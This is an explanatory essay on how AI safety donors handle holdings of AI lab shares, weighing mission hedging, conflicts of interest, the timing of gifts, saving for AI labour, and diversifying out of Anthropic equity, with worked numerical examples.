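Suppose a dollar normally does two units of good, but only one if AI disappoints and three after an accident. Suppose also that AI shares halve in either kind of crash. If about 90% of the field's money is in lab shares, as the earlier estimate suggested, the field loses 45% of its money. By Berger's rule, each remaining dollar then does about 1.8 times as much good as it would have if the field had not lost that money.

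| Cause of the crash | Good per dollar from the change in need | Good per dollar once other donors are poorer |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 1 | 1.8 |
| Recession or higher interest rates | 2 | 3.6 |
| Accident at a lab | 3 | 5.5 |

Without a crash, a dollar is worth two units. It is worth almost as much if AI disappoints, which is the case that favours the hedge, and far more after any other kind of crash. The one donor with money in bonds would be in a very strong position. The calculation leaves out Todd's worry that safety advocates would look like alarmists after a crash and struggle to change policy for some years. That would lower the value of money for advocacy, though probably not for technical research.

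A very pessimistic donor might go further and hold assets that gain when AI shares fall. One reply to Todd argued that if safety is likely to succeed only when AI slows down, the donor should be rich in that world. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe should bet against the market to show that they mean it. A 2024 model reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) finds that a high estimate of doom affects how much an investor saves, but not the best mix of shares and other assets. The investor in the model spends the money on himself, however, so the model does not show whether a grant is worth more in a slump.

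### What the hedge costs

Many ordinary people also have reason to buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If enough of them do, they push up the price and lower the return that later buyers can expect. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this effect. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and most of one appendix. AI agents wrote the rest from his outline, and he says that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as stated.

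Chen's model includes a small chance each year of a *singularity*, a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When this happens, the economy's total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share halves, so it consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. AI stocks therefore pay out most when households are poorest. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household after the jump as before.

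Households cannot buy the founders' stakes and unlisted shares that gain the most, so they bid up the AI shares they can buy. The first two columns below are Chen's ratios of share price to yearly dividend. The expected returns follow from his equations, though he does not report them. None of the figures account for extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price ratio, AI shares | Price ratio, other shares | Expected return, AI shares | Expected return, other shares |
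|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 7.3% | 9.9% |

The hedge costs between 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points a year. On a $10 billion fund, the higher figure is $260 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give out in seven years at its 2025 rate. Under the formula from the 2022 models, with 30% volatility for the shares and 15% for the pace of AI, the hedge is worth its cost only if its correlation with AI progress is at least 0.4 to 0.6. Dickens thought a carefully chosen portfolio might reach 0.4 or 0.5. If the value of a dollar varies by 36% a year, as Vollmer assumes, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough.

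The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares in Chen's model, because the insurance they provide is worthless to investors who don't survive. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and a 20% chance that it kills everyone, the price ratio for AI shares drops from 26.5 to 20.5. This discount is not much use to a safety donor. Extinction in the model happens at the same moment as the singularity, so AI shares cannot rise first and pay for work that might prevent extinction.

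Chen chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism. His evidence is little more than the rise of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and he concedes that growing profits explain part of that. The premium would mostly disappear if households could buy the shares now closed to them, so each lab that lists on the stock market should reduce it a little. If the premium exists, a founder or early investor already owns the insurance that new buyers want, and collects the premium by selling.

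Interest rates are another way in which expectations about AI reach share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save today, and people who expect to die have less reason still. In the standard formula, leaving risk aside,

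real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

With impatience at 1%, γ at 2 and growth at 2%, the rate is 5%. If investors come to expect 4% growth, the rate rises to 9%.

Faster growth raises future dividends, but the higher interest rate makes those dividends worth less today. A share whose dividends grow at a steady rate is worth its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. In this example, the average share falls from 33 to 20 times its yearly dividend, so good news about AI lowers its price by 40%. AI shares hold their value only if investors raise their forecast of AI companies' dividend growth from 2% to 6%. An AI boom could therefore hurt a donor who hedges with a broad index, and higher rates especially reduce the value of labs whose profits lie far in the future.

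In the forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low at the time, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. A donor who believes the second explanation has reason to think AI shares are cheap, which would help justify the very large holdings that the 2022 formulas cannot.

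Others dispute how closely interest rates track expectations about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Trammell's work suggests one reason this matters. If growth brings new products that people will badly want to afford, they may save more in advance, which holds rates down. By contrast, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households' control of AI labour will depend on their wealth when transformative AI arrives, and finds that rates rise substantially beforehand even under moderate assumptions.

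### How much risk should a donor take?

Before 2022, much of the advice within effective altruism was that donors should take more financial risk than other investors. Trammell argued against this in 2023. By his reading of their reports, large American foundations hold about 70% in shares, 10% in cash and bonds and 20% in other assets. He thought this ordinary caution was closer to right than his own earlier advice.

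The argument for taking more investment risk usually starts from the point that a small donor's gains barely change how much good a dollar can do. Trammell responded with the example of a billionaire who splits $1 billion among 1,000 managers and wants 60% of it in shares. If 999 managers each hold 60% in shares, the last one should too, even though she controls only a thousandth of the money. Being small justifies extra risk only if the donor's investments do not move with those of other donors.

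He also agreed with *When to diversify?* that donors should offset the risks others in their field already carry. A safety donor without lab shares would therefore help the field more by holding bonds than by buying Nvidia.

He treated future donors in the same way. New donors to these causes have tended to come from technology start-ups, whose fortunes depend on the stock market, so the money expected from them is more like a large holding of risky shares. Anthropic's staff, most of whose giving is still to come, are a good example. A common model instead compares future donors to a young worker's future wages, which are fairly safe and so let the worker take risks with savings.

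The disagreement is also about γ, which in the 2022 models measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. Trammell applied Merton's formula with a 6% expected return on shares, a 1% safe return and 14% volatility. Under these assumptions, an investor with 60% of their wealth in shares is acting as if γ were about 4.25. If γ were 1, the formula would put 255% of wealth in shares, which means borrowing heavily.

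An Open Philanthropy staff member, giving his own views, replied that the organization's estimate for GiveWell's top charities was only about 0.38, meaning that 10% more spending makes the next dollar about 3.8% less effective. He argued that returns diminish slowly in a field with many kinds of projects, because a donor can always move on to the next kind. Trammell agreed that variety was a strong reason to take more risk. But he objected that the estimate holds other people's spending fixed, whereas in a slump governments, other donors and poor households all have less to spend.

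With a value of 0.38, the formula implies that a foundation should hold shares worth nearly seven times its wealth. The Open Philanthropy employee did not recommend this, and said he did not trust such models for deciding how much risk to take. His evidence comes from global health, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI safety. Returns probably diminish faster in AI safety, because a few donors supply most of the money and too few people can assess grants.

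Another critic thought that Trammell's own list of arguments favoured more risk, because the problems charities work on are less tied to the stock market than an ordinary investor's spending is. He also pointed out that "safe" bonds can lose money. American government bonds as a group lost about 13% in 2022, when only something close to cash would have held its value.

Trammell's point about the cost of changing spending has probably held up best. People dislike sudden spending cuts partly because moving house and changing jobs are expensive, and organisations face similar costs. A safety group that lays off a third of its researchers in a crash cannot easily rehire them when the market recovers. Merton's formula and the hedging models built on it leave out these costs, so they make volatile assets look better than they are for a funder that pays salaries.

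One reader suggested that if markets underestimate the chances of both a boom and a crash, a donor can own AI shares together with *put options*, contracts that pay out if a share falls below a set price. In the discussion under Todd's post, a reader quoted about $13 for a one-year option that would pay if Nvidia fell below $450, roughly half its price at the time. The option cost about 1.4% of the share price, but it would cover only losses below $450.

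### The conflict of interest

The most heated reply to Todd came from a critic who thought that safety donors should not own shares in AI companies at all, any more than climate donors should own shares in oil companies or animal welfare donors in factory farms. He worried less that this would help the companies than that it would distort the donors' judgement. Someone whose lab shares might still rise tenfold has an incentive to believe that AGI is many years away, that the labs are behaving well, and that a pause in AI development is impossible.

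A defender replied that donors could hold the shares in a donor-advised fund or a foundation, so they could not profit personally. Moskovitz and Tuna did something similar when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. The critic answered that people also want to be able to give away a billion dollars, and that this wish could bias them just as much. He seems to be right. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, all in lab shares, and gives away $100 million a year. If a pause it campaigned for lowered the shares' value by 30%, the foundation would lose $300 million, or three years of grants. Its staff could sincerely persuade themselves that other projects are a better use of money.

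Chen's model contains a similar effect. Households that cannot buy the labs' private shares may choose to block AI development, even when it is more likely to help than to hurt them. If they can buy the shares, they stop wanting to block it, because they receive part of the gains. Chen notes that this result holds only if the model leaves out extinction, which is what many safety donors fear most. A donor who comes to oppose a pause after buying lab shares may be judging the effect on their income correctly but neglecting the risk of extinction.

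Todd said that he was "pretty worried" about bias and lost credibility, but thought donors would give up too much by selling. In a world that AI transforms, a donor without AI shares would miss more than 90% of the possible gains, and he doubted that the conflict of interest would make the money ten times less useful. His comparison assumes that the donor can still spend the gains well in that world, which Forethought doubts. The gains would also come later, while the conflict matters now, because donors are already deciding which laws and critics of the labs to support.

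Selling part of the holding reduces both the conflict and the risk. If the foundation above kept 20% of its money in lab shares, the same pause would cost it 6% of its assets, which is less than it grants in a year. The critic accepted ordinary index funds, although about 30% of the S&P 500 was then in large technology companies. Another participant suggested funds that weight every company equally.

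A funder can also leave the choice of grants to people who own no AI shares. Coefficient recommends grants but does not control Tuna and Moskovitz's money, and its grantees disagree strongly with one another about AI risk. But Berger wrote in 2024 that the two had become more involved, and that some decisions his staff would once have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. No one in these debates produced evidence that a donor's AI holdings had changed a particular grant. An outsider would have difficulty finding any, because the grants most likely to be affected are the ones a funder never makes.

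## Late 2025 to mid-2026: the case for selling lab shares and giving early

A donor who sells lab shares still has to choose between giving the money away and investing it in something else. In the autumn of 2025, a long post on LessWrong argued that AI lab shareholders who planned to donate part of their equity to reduce AI risk should sell and donate most of that part right away, even if the shares kept rising much faster than the market. The post acknowledged that it was one-sided, on the assumption that lab employees already knew the arguments for holding on to their shares.

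### The argument for giving now

The main argument for giving early was that far more safety money would arrive within one or two years. Safety donors were worth tens of billions of dollars but gave away only hundreds of millions a year, a few percent of their wealth, largely because they could not sell their shares. Giving would rise as the labs let staff sell. If Anthropic's value rose another fivefold, several employees might each set up a foundation like Open Philanthropy. Governments and billionaires from outside the field might add more. Because returns diminish within each year, a dollar does more good in a year when total giving is low.

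People in the field had made this kind of forecast before. One commenter had expected a surge of donors after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the surge never seemed to come. Another replied that the collapse of FTX had hidden real growth, and offered to bet that there would be much more money within two years. The 2026 spending estimates, discussed below, suggest that the second commenter would have won.

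The post also argued that good projects were already going without money. Its evidence was mostly anecdotal: grantmakers' accounts, half-funded proposals on Manifund (a website where donors back projects directly), and groups that had nearly missed out on funding in the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A proposal can lack money because funders rejected it, so a list of unfunded projects is weak evidence of a shortage. One reader who enjoyed the post was disappointed by the charities it recommended. For example, he doubted that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added much when the labs ran their own tests, and he worried that its measurements might help the labs build stronger models.

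The case for giving early was stronger for political work. Safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence American policy, while people in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. If the industry spent $100 million in a year, another $10 million would raise the safety side's share of the total from 9% to 17%. Saving the money for a later fight would gain little, because the industry's donors also own AI shares, and a boom that made safety donors ten times richer would do much the same for them. Donations will probably also matter less once an accident or mass unemployment makes voters care about AI, because politicians will follow voters more closely.

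Advocates of giving early compared early grants to shares in a growing company. A safety group that gets money now can hire sooner, train people who go on to train others, and raise more later. Lobbyists need years to earn officials' trust, and modest laws can lead to stronger ones. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was weak, but it set precedents for the much stronger act of 1964.

But this kind of growth depends on later donors. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post from December 2025, recalled the months before FTX fell, when effective altruists were just starting to adjust to having a lot more money. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. A few months later that money was gone, and more groups than before were competing for the remaining funding. An early grant is therefore worth most when its donor can afford a second one. Drawing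 on his work advising large donors, Jack Lewars (2026) argues in *Most donors get risk wrong* that writing one cheque and then being unable to follow it up is often worse than writing none. He suggests working out in advance how much one can commit over two years.

The authors' remaining reasons concerned the lab shares themselves. They accepted that safety donors should own a lot of AI, partly as a mission hedge, but suspected that the donors owned too much. They also argued that the correlation mission hedgers rely on is a reason to sell. If lab shares soar, timelines are probably short and donors will regret not having spent sooner. If timelines are long, the shares will probably do less well anyway. A mission hedger would reply that money is most useful when timelines are short, which is plausible for grants that researchers can use at once but not for starting new organisations.

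Another reader objected to Anthropic shares in particular. A donor who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible lab will have the most money if Anthropic wins, when donations matter less, and the least if Meta or a Chinese developer pulls ahead. Even a convinced mission hedger could sell Anthropic shares for that reason. But neither this objection nor the point about concentration is a reason to give the money away quickly, since the donor could buy shares in other AI companies instead.

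### Kaufman's example

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) made the case for ordinary donors with no lab equity to give early. Jeff Kaufman runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which tries to detect new pandemics early. He normally gives away half his income, and that December he was considering dipping into his savings to give more, because many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and the prediction market forecast was that the company would go public around June 2027.

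Kaufman imagined that he had $200,000 to give to his favourite charity, and that other people would give it $1 million that year and $10 million the next. If he split his gift evenly, the charity would have $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gave it all in the first year, the charity would have $1.2 million and then $10 million, which is 9% more in the first year and only 1% less in the second. He knew from experience that programmes take time to grow, so he thought the charity would make better use of the smoother income. He also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

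Under the logarithmic rule, a saved dollar does as much good as a dollar given today only if it grows as fast as the charity's income. With Kaufman's numbers, his savings would have to grow more than eightfold in a year. That result depends almost entirely on the tenfold jump in other people's giving, which readers of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned. One thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public. Another had seen very few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall, and expected some disappointment. A third calculated that, since funders connected with effective altruism were giving about $900 million a year, a tenfold rise meant about $9 billion, or 3% of the $300 billion valuation that Kaufman had used. Anthropic's shareholders could manage that, but only if a good number of them gave every year.

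The same reader objected more generally that large funders such as Coefficient also knew the money was coming. The reader argued that they should already have moved their grants forward until a dollar did as much good in one year as in the next, so Kaufman would gain nothing by moving his. This would be right if large funders could spend as fast as they liked, but Coefficient admitted in its review of 2024 that it had been too slow to expand its spending on technical safety research, which it blamed partly on the difficulty of hiring senior staff. A funder in that position cannot move much money forward, so small donors probably still have a gap to fill.

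Other readers pointed out that the advice depends on the cause. Anthropic's staff will probably fund research into how models work internally, so a donor who likes that research should give before they do. But they are unlikely to fund campaigns to pause AI, so money for those campaigns may be as scarce in 2028 as it is today. Kaufman's reason for giving early therefore doesn't apply to pause campaigns, though their supporters may have other reasons, such as an approaching election.

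### What a donor might learn in a year

The most popular objection on LessWrong was that donors would know more a year later. The commenter who raised it had put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund the year before, and had since concluded that the best opportunities were ones such a fund cannot support.

Another commenter illustrated the idea with numbers they said were invented. Suppose $1 given to your favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. If you were certain it would still be your favourite, waiting would be better only if your investments returned more than 70%. But you may change your mind, so you might value $1.40 that you can spend on anything next year as much as $1.70 that you must spend on today's favourite. In that case, waiting is better whenever the return is above 40%.

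In this example, the freedom to change your mind yields about 21% more good per dollar (1.70/1.40). A one-in-five chance of finding a project twice as good would add almost as much, and such a chance doesn't seem far-fetched in a field this young.

The example treats the return on the money and the falling value of a dollar as separate. For holders of lab shares they are connected, because most other safety donors own the same shares. Under the logarithmic rule, a gain that all donors share cancels out, however large. That leaves the 21% gain from learning to weigh against the growth in giving by people who could not sell before. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if those new donors will raise the field's total giving by less than about 21%. Kaufman expected ten times as much giving, and even the most cautious readers of his post expected some increase.

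But the cancellation takes time, because people who cannot sell their shares cannot spend the gains. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by the summer, while safety spending grew far more slowly. A donor who sold shares that summer and gave the money away right away did better than one who did the same in February.

Donors also learn by giving. The commenter who regretted the donor-advised fund had not tried to make a grant that year, and someone replied that trying might have led them to the political groups sooner. Other funders also learn from a grant to a new kind of project. A longtime forum member thought that the argument for waiting had been reasonable in earlier years but that the field was now in its endgame. He suggested that donors list the questions that would change their minds and pay people to answer them. But he half hoped lab shareholders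 would wait anyway, because he expected many of them to fund the wrong things.

### Is money the limit?

Some readers doubted that money was scarce. One thought that Open Philanthropy could probably already spend ten times as much without running short of cash, and that it didn't because it was too cautious and unable to scale up its grantmaking. If so, a large influx of new money in 2027 would not make today's dollar more valuable, because a lack of money was not holding the field back in either year.

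Coefficient's record supports part of this. Its technical safety team tripled its staff in 2025, to just three grant investigators by November, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million. One of Coefficient's grantmakers said that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. So the worthwhile projects and the money to fund them were already available before the team grew.

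But if the main funder is short of staff, good projects go without money, which was the claim made on LessWrong. Both sides could be right, in which case the advice depends on the donor. Donors who can find and judge projects provide a scarce skill, while those who give to a large fund mostly add to money that is already waiting to be spent.

Coefficient also has funding gaps that more staff would not fill. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work by early 2025, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks, and as a private foundation it cannot pay for political campaigns. Coefficient estimated that a dollar given to the opportunities it recommends to outside donors does two to five times as much good as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

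The 2026 post *We need unhobbled donors* argued for early giving because of such gaps. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, and large funders are better at expanding proven groups than at starting new ones. A small donor who backs a founder in 2026 therefore helps decide which organisations a billionaire can expand in 2028. Some groups also need donors without ties to the labs. METR, for instance, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation because it tests OpenAI's models.

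The post predicted that the new money would arrive slowly, since the OpenAI Foundation had set no timetable for the $25 billion it had promised and Anthropic had not yet announced a listing. This weakens the argument for giving before the new money arrives. If that money is still two years away, funding will be nearly as scarce next year as it is now, and waiting a year will do less harm than Kaufman feared. The remaining reasons to give early are that new organisations need time to grow and that elections have fixed dates.

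Raising salaries would let funders spend more without needing many more grantmakers. One reader of the LessWrong post said they had stopped working on AI safety because jobs outside the labs paid too little to raise children in San Francisco. Another replied that plenty of competent people would do the work for less than $50,000 a year, and that one six-month grant of £10,000 had produced one of the most admired papers on a leading research forum. Higher salaries might well attract experienced people from the labs, but if those figures are right, limited money should go first to people who would work for less and have no funding.

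### How much money there is

By mid-2026, an adviser to AI safety donors estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to safety nonprofits that year, about $1.2 billion of it through Coefficient, and that the total was growing about 1.6-fold a year. The Coefficient figure is hard to reconcile with the $2 billion that Coefficient expected to give to all causes in 2026, about half of it for global health. The $1.2 billion may include grants that cover several years. An estimate from that spring had put the field's spending at about $1 billion. Either total is several times the one described on LessWrong less than a year earlier, though that one may have covered less.

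The adviser thought that more than $100 billion, in present value, would eventually be available for safety philanthropy. Much of it would come from Anthropic, and the guesses behind that part are explicit:

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Part of that share likely to fund good AI safety work | Share of Anthropic going to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
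| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The total is 7.5%, which the adviser rounded down to 7%, or about $68 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The founders have pledged 80%, but the adviser expects only about a fifth of what they give to fund good safety work. If the founders and staff put half as much into safety, the total falls by more than a third. The spring estimate of the available money was almost $100 billion, with a note that another informed person thought $40 billion.

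Nonprofits can use only a small part of this. The adviser assumed that safety funds double every year while the nonprofits' budgets grow 1.6-fold, so each year's grants cost 80% as much in today's money as the year before's. All the grants made until AI far surpasses people would then cost about $7 billion in today's money. That total depends heavily on the assumed return. If the funds grew 20% a year instead, six years of grants starting at $1.5 billion would cost about $21 billion. Even that is much less than $100 billion, so most of the money would need some other use.

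The adviser compared the uses by how much $1 million, in present value, would reduce the chance of an AI takeover.

| Use of the next $1 million | Reduction in the chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits today | 1.5 in a million |
| AI labour for safety work later, with average investment returns | 0.4 in a million |
| AI labour for safety work later, with exceptional returns | 1 in a million |
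| Buying influence over the long-term future after AI surpasses people | 0.5 in a million |

If the first figure held for a whole billion dollars, that money would lower the chance of a takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The adviser concluded that marginal money was still very valuable and that the field was spending too little. By these estimates, a dollar given to nonprofits today does nearly four times as much good as a dollar saved at average returns, and 1.5 times as much as one saved at exceptional returns. The adviser called the estimates for later uses unstable, and nobody has measured any of these effects. The gap would close as spending rises. The spring estimate was that doubling the field's budget would halve what the next dollar achieves, so after two doublings, to about $6 billion a year, giving to nonprofits would do no more good than saving at average returns and buying AI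 labour later.

### Saving the money for AI labour

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, made the strongest case for waiting in its podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves so fast that years of progress happen in months. They argued that a donor who expects one can plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before it comes, because markets have not priced it in. MacAskill and Davidson expect the best opportunities during the explosion itself, whereas most people treat the arrival of advanced AI as a deadline for spending. Instead of struggling to find staff, a foundation could then hire millions of AI systems as researchers to work on defences against biological weapons, computer security and understanding AI systems.

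MacAskill's own doubt was that philanthropy may grow well only through step-by-step trial and error in the real world, which adding AI workers can't speed up. Both men also thought the case was much weaker for small donors.

MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give about 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) replied in August, in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, that the donor should give 30% to 50%. Spread evenly, Carol N's figure is 9% to 15% of the current budget each year, compared with 1.5% for MacAskill's. For a funder who expects AGI around 2030, the optimal-timing models favoured rates closer to Carol N's, or higher, but they left out the possibility of hiring AI workers.

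Her main objection was that the donors MacAskill would be competing with later already own AI shares. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the money in the field. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are about to start giving will have become $1 trillion, and their share will be 1%. The $100 billion looks too high for AI safety, since it is close to Ransohoff's upper figure for giving to every cause from lab equity. If a tenth of it went to safety, the donor who waited would supply about 9% of the money. On this comparison, giving now is still better unless AI labour makes each later dollar at least five times as useful.

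It may not, because the companies that own the computers may prefer to use them, or governments may take control of them. The adviser who hopes to spend most safety money this way was not sure that donors would be able to buy computing power at all. Carol N thought that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve AI safety sounded a lot like letting AI take over, and she would rather donors spend while people still have power. She also doubted that a foundation could go from small grants to enormous ones without years of practice.

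The two sides disagree less about the next few years than the percentages suggest. MacAskill agreed that donors should fund today's best opportunities, which he put at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thought the best grants might be those that prepare the field to use much more money later. Carol N thought most ordinary safety grants do this, because they start organisations and teach funders what works. She also cited the $20 billion that candidates and their supporters would spend on the 2026 American elections as a sign of how much more donors could usefully spend.

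*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argued that by the time the money arrives, humanity will either have already lost or be winning and have plenty of funds. One reader attributed the disagreement to different values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he cares a great deal about steering towards the best of them, and a donor may be able to do that better during the explosion. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has much less reason to save.

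### Getting the money out

Many of the people this advice was meant for could not follow it. Before a company lists, its staff can usually sell shares only in a *tender offer*, a sale the company organises at a fixed price. OpenAI's employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares in one. In Anthropic's sale of spring 2026, buyers lined up with about $6 billion and staff sold about $5 billion. According to an account based partly on private information, no one could sell more than $10 million, and staff's donor-advised funds could together sell only $250 million. Lewars attributes the shortfall to staff choosing to keep their shares, while the account suggests that many would have sold more of their charitable shares if the rules had let them. Both can be true, since the limits applied to charitable shares and to the largest holders, while other staff were free to sell and often didn't.

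*We need unhobbled donors* proposes that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. The donation adviser is less hopeful, because the employees' contracts forbid using the shares as collateral. A lender would have to rely on the employee's promise to repay, so the loan would be expensive.

A donor-advised fund solves the tax problem but limits where the money can go. It can give only to charities registered under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Groups registered under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. Candidates can accept no more than $7,000 from each donor. The LessWrong post advised against putting the proceeds of share sales into a donor-advised fund unless the donor was sure of wanting to fund only 501(c)(3) groups, on the grounds that some political work is far more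 effective than the best ordinary charity.

Tax and matching rules make that advice harder to justify. For an American in the top tax bracket, the deduction reduces the cost of a $1 gift to charity to 65 cents, so a lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as a charity to be worth funding instead. Anthropic also matches some employees' gifts of equity to charity, one for one in some cases and three for one for some early employees. The lobbying group then has to do about 3 times as much good with the smaller match and 6 times as much with the larger. An employee with the best match should probably use all of it on charities first and pay for politics out of the rest.

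Money can also sit unused in donor-advised funds. Americans had more than $326 billion in these funds in 2024, and in a typical year over a third of the accounts make no grants. Donors can partly address this by trading donations. A donor whose fund can pay only charities gives to a charity that a second donor likes, and the second donor gives the same amount in cash to a lobbying group that the first donor likes.

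A proposal from early 2025 applied the same idea to shares. In its example, Alice, an Anthropic employee, gives Manifund $25,000 of shares, which Anthropic's three-for-one match turns into $100,000. Dave, a donor from outside the company, gives Manifund $100,000 in cash. They then swap, so Alice can immediately grant the cash to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and Dave gets the right to direct the shares' value to charity once they can be sold. If the shares rise fivefold by the time Anthropic lists, he has $500,000 to give. By late April 2025 Anthropic had shown little interest, and the plan stalled.

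Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Manifund worked out the example, and $965 billion a little over a year later. Dave's shares would then have been worth somewhat less than $1.6 million, because Anthropic had issued new ones. Alice's $100,000 grant would have to have done as much good in 2025 as Dave's shares could do in 2026, which is possible for a training programme but a lot to ask. The swap would also have left safety donors with as many Anthropic shares as before and $100,000 less in cash, so it would have sped up their giving without reducing their dependence on the company.

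## 2026: diversifying out of Anthropic shares

In 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued that donors should sell most of the Anthropic equity meant for longtermist giving, which aims mainly to improve the far future, and put the proceeds into other investments. The writer thought these offer better returns, mostly because donors can buy them with borrowed money. Longtermist donors together also own so much of Anthropic that an extra dollar will do the least good in scenarios where Anthropic does best.

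Of the two reasons to diversify, the writer gave better returns about five times as much weight as overexposure. Some of the writer's collaborators disputed the claim about returns, so overexposure is the more secure reason.

### Too much of one company

Suppose longtermist donors together have $90 billion in Anthropic shares and $10 billion in other AI shares. Suppose also that Anthropic shares are equally likely to rise or fall by 50%, and that the other shares don't change in price. The table applies the logarithmic rule, where a dollar does 1 unit of good when the donors have $100 billion in total.

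| | Anthropic rises 50% | Anthropic falls 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' total wealth | $145 billion | $55 billion | $100 billion |
| Good from $1 kept in Anthropic | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Good from $1 moved to other AI shares | 0.69 | 1.82 | 1.25 |

A dollar in other AI shares has the same expected return as a dollar in Anthropic shares but does 29% more good. If the donors held only $20 billion in Anthropic, the advantage would be about 5%. The first sales therefore do much more good than the last, and the donors don't need to sell everything.

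Trammell accepted that small donors can take more risk when their investments do not move with everyone else's. A commenter on his post *Against much financial risk tolerance* thought this made more sense for people who join or found start-ups than for people who invest in them. Anthropic's early staff were in the first group when they joined. Now thousands of staff own shares in the same company and many plan to support the same causes, so their risks no longer average out.

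### Anthropic's success as a mission hedge

A donor could still defend holding the shares if safety money were more useful when Anthropic succeeds. To separate this question from the effect of the donors' own wealth, the writer asked how much good a 1% larger endowment would do. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1% increase does the same good at any endowment size, so if it does more or less good when Anthropic succeeds, the cause must be the way that success changes the world.

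The writer found that Anthropic leading could make donations more valuable in some ways and less valuable in others. Philanthropists would be more likely to get good access to the leading models and to turn their money into AI labour. But Anthropic would also do some safety work that another leading company would neglect, leaving harder problems for donors, and paying AI companies to carry out particular safety projects would be less promising. The writer thought money for improving futures without an AI takeover would be worth slightly more, since a takeover is a little less likely with Anthropic in front. That could be wrong if Anthropic's shares do best when timelines are short.

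The writer concluded that these effects add up to roughly zero, partly because the share price is a loose guide to which lab is ahead. Nobody has measured any of the effects. A donor who wants to hedge against fast AI progress in general keeps most of that hedge by switching to other AI companies. If Anthropic's volatility is 60%, an AI fund's is 25%, and Anthropic moves one for one with the fund, more than 80% of the variance in Anthropic's returns is specific to the company. A donor who switches gives up the company-specific return, but nobody has shown that this return is higher when grants are more useful.

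### What heavy selling would cost

Large sales would push the price down. The writer got a quick estimate from Claude of about an 8% price drop if holders sold a tenth of the company evenly over the six months after the listing, but called the figure unstable.

At the summer valuation of $965 billion, a tenth of Anthropic was worth $96.5 billion. If the price fell steadily by 8% during the sale, the sellers would receive about 4% less on average, or roughly $4 billion. Other shareholders would lose about $70 billion on paper, and Anthropic would have to issue 9% more shares to raise the same amount of money. A 4% loss is much smaller than the 29% advantage in the example above, but it would cancel most of the 5% advantage that remains once donors hold only a fifth of their money in Anthropic. The writer also pointed out that some of the price drop would happen no matter when the donors sold.

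The estimate leaves out how investors would react to news that the co-founders were selling most of their stock, which the writer thought might matter. Shares also carry votes, and the writer hoped the co-founders would receive stock with extra votes so that everyone could sell without giving up control of the company. In the November listing, each co-founder sold about $280 million of shares at $83, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was on average about 1.4% of their holdings, far too little to show how investors would react to a large sale.

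### Leaving Anthropic without leaving AI

The LessWrong writer suggested diversifying into other bets on AI, rather than the bonds or broad index funds that most such advice favours. Asked for examples, the writer named two AI hedge funds, Situational Awareness and Vara, as well as AI shares bought with borrowed money and call options on a semiconductor fund. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a set price, so it multiplies gains but can expire worthless. The writer admitted that this brief list would not persuade anyone.

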